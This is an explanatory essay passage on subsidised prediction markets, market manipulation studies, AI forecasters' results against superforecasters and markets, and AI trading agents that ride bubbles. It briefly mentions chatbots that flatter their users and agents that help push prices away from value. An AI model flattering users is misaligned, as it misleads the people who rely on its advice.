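Say b is 100 dollars, the public forecast is 90 percent and the agent believes the probability is 70 percent. If it lowers the forecast to 70, it loses 25 dollars if the event happens and gains 110 if it doesn't, so by its own estimate it gains about 15 dollars on average. Stopping at 80 percent would earn 13 dollars on average, and going down to 50 percent would earn 7.

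Traders usually meet this rule as an automated market maker, a program that sells shares in each outcome. A share pays 1 dollar if its outcome happens. Let q₁ to qₙ be the numbers of shares sold so far in the n possible outcomes. The program keeps track of a *cost function*, set out for software developers in Gnosis' *LMSR Primer*:

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of one more share in outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. The prices always add to 1 dollar, so people can read them as probabilities. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, write that this formulation "seems most natural". It also makes the market maker's largest possible loss easy to find.

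Before anyone trades, every q is zero and C is b × ln(n). When trading ends, traders have paid C − b × ln(n) in total, and the market maker owes qᵢ dollars to the holders of the winning shares. C is never smaller than qᵢ, because e^(qᵢ/b) is one of the terms in the sum, so the market maker never loses more than b × ln(n), however many people trade. If b is 100 dollars, the maximum loss is about 69 dollars for a yes-or-no question and 230 dollars for a question with ten possible answers.

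A patron has to put up that money, which replaces the usual source of an arbitrageur's profit. In an ordinary betting market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so informed traders need mistaken amateurs to bet against. If everyone is sensible, nobody wants to bet. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* presents market scoring rules as a solution to the thin trading and irrational participation that result. With the patron's money, informed traders can expect to profit even when no amateurs take part.

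Amateurs who trade cost the patron nothing extra. If one trader pushes the forecast from 50 to 90 percent and another brings it back to 70, the patron pays only for the move from 50 to 70. The trader who overshot in effect pays the one who corrected the error, who would have earned more by correcting a larger one.

A larger b makes the price harder to move and the subsidy more expensive. The patron can save money by opening the market at realistic odds. With an opening forecast of 90 percent, the expected cost is at most 33 dollars if that forecast is accurate, but the cost could reach 230 dollars if the unlikely outcome happens and traders predict it. Hanson also proves that a patron who has paid for markets on several questions can cover every combination of their answers at no extra cost, though computing all those prices may be extremely hard.

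### Answers that come late or never

Suppose traders won't learn for ten years whether the event happens. The agent thinks it has a 70 percent chance, and a "yes" share, which pays a dollar if it happens, costs 50 cents. If money earns 5 percent a year elsewhere, a 70 percent chance of a dollar in ten years is worth only 43 cents today, so the agent won't buy and the price stays at 50 cents. The organiser could fix this by paying interest on traders' stakes, but that would add to the cost of the subsidy or require somebody to invest the stakes safely.

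Prediction markets can't settle some causal questions because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of whether voting for the Democrats harms the American economy. Traders can bet on whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win, but a bad economy might be the reason they win, so the result wouldn't show what their victory causes.

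You can still put such a question to an AI forecaster. A developer could train it on questions that do get answers and hope its honesty and skill carry over. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a leading test of AI forecasters, found about a year earlier that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using a computer strategy game to study causal questions, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

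Allowing resale can reward agents for making a forecast worse, even when the question is settled promptly. Suppose the right forecast is 50 percent and the market is already there, but an agent expects an enthusiastic crowd to push it to 90 next week. The agent spends 51 dollars on "yes" shares, which moves the forecast to 70. After the crowd raises it to 90, the agent sells the shares back for 72 dollars, making a 21-dollar profit whatever the outcome. If it had to hold the shares until the question was settled, it would lose nearly 9 dollars on average.

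A subsidised market can also reward traders for riding a collective error instead of correcting it. An organiser could forbid resale, but traders would then be less willing to take part because they couldn't get their money out. An employer with its own AI forecaster can avoid the problem more easily by scoring every forecast against the outcome and giving the agent nothing to resell.

### Pushing the price on purpose

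Some traders care about the forecast itself. A candidate may be willing to lose money on a bet to look like the favourite.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how well markets recover from such trades. They used Manifold, a website where people bet with a currency they could then donate to charity. In 817 markets, chosen partly because they were cheap to move, the researchers randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5, or did nothing. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference in average prices came from their uninformed bets.

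The gap between the two manipulated groups started at 10 points and was still 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Each push could cost at most the equivalent of 2 dollars.

Other traders may have taken the new price as a sign that someone had information, much as people in a cascade treat earlier choices as evidence. Prices recovered better in busier markets, in markets with more traders, and where another forecasting site gave an independent estimate for the same question. A follow-up with a currency worth real dollars gave similar results.

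These markets were small, with 27 traders each on average, and undoing a 2-dollar push can't have been very profitable. Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that a larger push would have looked less plausible and faded faster. They describe an earlier experiment in which Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and then cancelled them. The effect seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

Manipulators can make a market more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who loses money to informed traders. These losses give people more reason to become informed, so the manipulator unintentionally plays the same role as Hanson's patron. When the other traders are more uncertain about which way the manipulator wants to push the price, the price can be more accurate on average.

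That requires informed traders who notice and have the money to respond, which the Manifold markets seem to have lacked. The laboratory evidence is also mixed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008), some traders had a stake in what outside observers would conclude from the price. Those traders tried to mislead the observers, but the observers' forecasts got no worse. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) found that managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

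### How well AI forecasters could correct a market

All these schemes need participants who can see the error. On that, AI systems have improved very quickly.

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly matches a team of AI bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best bots finished 0.26 points a question behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be due to luck. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so choosing good bots mattered much more than having many.

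In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The humans had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a frozen snapshot of people. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute had listed the same weakness among its caveats. Live contests point the same way in any case. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, AI agents held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

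A forecaster can match experts without correcting a market. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from forecasting platforms and shows forecasters the current price or crowd forecast for each. A forecaster who copied that number would do rather well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after allowing for the luck involved in running 527 tests.

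The superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI came close. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the numbers, so their results deserve more weight than if they had been picked afterwards for their high scores. Taken alone, each beat the market by more than chance would easily explain. The test was also strict because it scored forecasters against a price ten days newer than the one they had seen.

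Dominus also looked at how the institute's own baseline models performed without seeing the market price. They scored 51.5 points on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 50. With the price they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have earned by repeating it. These simple models got almost all their accuracy from the crowd, so a market full of them would have very little information to collect.

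An agent can improve a market without being more accurate than it, if the two make errors on different questions. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) reports that a system called AIA Forecaster did worse than the prices in busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the prices did better than the prices alone. For studying correction, testing whether an agent's forecasts add accuracy to market prices is more useful than ranking the agent against humans.

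In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a start-up founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He doesn't expect to repeat it, because his AI has already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs are competing for the rest. If that is right, Friedman's mechanism is at work, and profits are shrinking as the mispricings disappear. But this is only the founder's account, and a trader who was good at predicting the crowd could tell the same story. By contrast, the general-purpose models that traded on the same exchange in early 2026 lost money.

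Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters both keep underestimating the progress of AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Proper scoring rules can't prevent a mistake like this, since everyone is already reporting what they believe.

### Obstacles that better pay doesn't remove

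An agent that wants to correct an error may have no way to do it. In Ouyang and Sui's share markets, the sensible agents could do nothing more once they had sold their shares. Allowing short sales would let them keep betting against the error. Prediction markets rarely have this problem, because anyone who thinks "yes" is too expensive can buy "no". But being able to bet against an error helps only if agents want to do so. Chinese hedge funds kept their overpriced shares when short selling became easier, and Hoare's Bank could have sold short in 1720 but bought instead.

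Others who would correct an error can't wait long enough to be proved right. Longer notice periods for client withdrawals would have helped Tiger in 1999. Employers can also lengthen a trader's horizon by holding back her bonus until it is clear whether her trades were right. An AI agent is easier to make patient because it has no living expenses, but its owner decides how long it can wait.

Public disclosure can help informed traders act together. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a bubble survives because traders who know about it don't know how many others do. Suppose a regulator published the valuations that the main AI trading systems gave each share. If most of them valued a share at $100 while it traded at $130, everyone would know that everyone knew it was overpriced, and waiting to sell would no longer be profitable. But if few of the systems had spotted the overpricing, traders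 riding the bubble would learn from the disclosure that they had plenty of time before it burst.

What the regulator discloses matters a lot, because estimates of value help agents who trade on value, while details of who will buy next, and at what price, help those who trade ahead of the crowd. Publishing totals may be a reasonable compromise. Stein's arbitrageurs could then see how many others were making the same trade, without seeing anybody's next order.

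Liability works best when it is clear who caused the harm. For example, a hotel might earn 20 dollars from each guest who overlooks a fee. If it has to refund anyone who complains, but only one in four does, refunds cost it an average of 5 dollars per guest and the fee is still profitable. The hotel would have to owe each complainer at least 80 dollars to eliminate the profit. Hotels would then have to cover their costs through the room price, and those without hidden fees could compete.

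Borrowing is harder, because a fund that has just collapsed can't compensate the other funds whose shares it dragged down. The capital rules Stein suggests are more practical because they act before the damage. Ordinary riding is harder still, because a trader who sells a share for 130 dollars when she thinks it is worth 100 hasn't lied to anyone, and the buyer wanted it. A court that made her compensate the buyer would also discourage the arbitrageur, who makes the same trade for the opposite reason.

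None of this deals with mistakes that agents share. Dealing with those requires testing models together. Ross and colleagues point out that standard tests of a single model don't measure how correlated its trading is with other models' trading. An auditor could repeat their comparison with every widely used trading model. Some of the tests should include a convincing falsehood, because agreement is harmless, and speeds up correction, when the models are right.

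It is less obvious how a regulator should respond to a bad test result. Telling firms to buy from different developers might achieve little, because competing models make similar errors. It would be more direct to limit how much of a market can depend on models that fail the same test, or to require the firms that use them to hold larger reserves. Either measure would cost those firms money and might deprive the market of its most accurate traders.

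### Loyal agents

Requiring each AI to serve its own user well would stop chatbots from flattering their users, but it would not be enough. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* compares a good AI adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health and not simply the patient's wishes. An adviser with such a duty would tell its user unwelcome truths.

Riding is different, because it can be in the client's interest. Suppose a client asks her agent for the best return it can get. The agent knows that a share priced at 130 dollars is worth 100, and has good reason to expect the price to reach 150 next month. An honest agent will tell her this and buy if she still wants the profit. It has deceived nobody and done its job well. If ten thousand clients have agents like this, every agent may serve its client faithfully while the price moves further from what the share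 is worth.

The essay's comparison with doctors also covers their duties to public health, which sometimes override what is best for the patient. It proposes a similar duty for AI advisers but describes the right balance as an open question. The commercial difficulty seems at least as large as the philosophical one. A client who learns that her agent turns down profitable trades for the good of the market can switch to one that doesn't. Stabilising instructions have the same problem, since a firm that adopts them alone loses money, so the duty would probably have to bind every agent.

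The essay describes a similar danger in advice about AI itself. It argues that if some groups follow the advice of cautious models while others race ahead, a "stag hunt", in which everyone is happy to cooperate as long as the others do, becomes a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each does better by defecting whatever the others do. It therefore considers shared institutions that connect many agents, such as structured debates, more promising than improving each model separately. This fits the evidence from markets, where the same agents produced accurate prices or bubbles depending on who else was trading and what earned them points.

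User alignment does help a lot in some cases. A saver who plans to live on dividends for thirty years wants to know what a share is worth, so an agent loyal to her will help correct the price. Scale may also help. If one company's agents serve both the client who sells at 150 and the client who buys, riding the error only moves money from one customer to another, minus fees. A company with a large enough share of the market might then prefer agents that don't ride errors, but its agents would also give most of the market the same blind spots.

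### Better public reasoning, and who would pay for it

Forethought, which studies how AI could affect society, describes an optimistic future in which AI tools could attach corrections to misleading posts wherever they appear, flag manipulative wording, trace claims to their sources, and show how often a politician or company has been right. Everyone would have access to forecasts as good as a superforecaster's, and lying would become harder because claims would be easier to check.

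Forethought argues that this could be self-reinforcing. People who reason better choose better tools, and accurate writing by today's models becomes training data for the next. The same loops can also make reasoning worse, and Forethought lists many reasons they might. Early tools with serious faults could win people's trust and be hard to displace. Users can't easily tell whether a tool is accurate, which helps fake experts and flattering chatbots succeed. Forethought thinks either direction is possible, so early choices matter a great deal.

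Part of the optimistic case has already come true. The author of *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked one AI forecaster whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources and answered 7 percent, in five minutes, for 8 dollars. A second AI said 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10. A human team would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. (Two AIs agreeing is weaker evidence than it looks, for the reasons that apply to AI judges.)

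People may not act on such answers. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* observes that people post false claims they could have checked in a moment with the well-informed AI on their phones. Its author admits to a lapse of his own. When two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty his movement is working for at 1 to 2 percent, he decided that the question was outside their competence. He may well be right, but most people could give the same reason for dismissing a forecast they dislike.

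Public forecasts also have a funding problem. A trading firm with a better estimate than the market's wants to keep it secret, at least until it has bought or sold. It may then want to publish, as short sellers sometimes do. But no firm profits from correcting a belief that nobody trades on.

The amounts are small for governments, which already pay for weather forecasts and official statistics. Subsidising 1,000 yes-or-no questions with b at 100 dollars would cost at most about 69,000 dollars, and asking one AI forecaster all of them would cost about 8,000 dollars. Large pension funds are another possible funder, because they own part of nearly every company and so can't all get out of a bubble by selling to somebody else. AI developers have the money and the models, but *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that they have an incentive to train away any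 concerns their models might raise about AI development.

Hanson's market offers some protection against a funder with an agenda. The funder chooses the questions, but if she also trades to push the answers her way, better-informed traders will take her money. She could still leave out questions whose answers she doesn't want to see.
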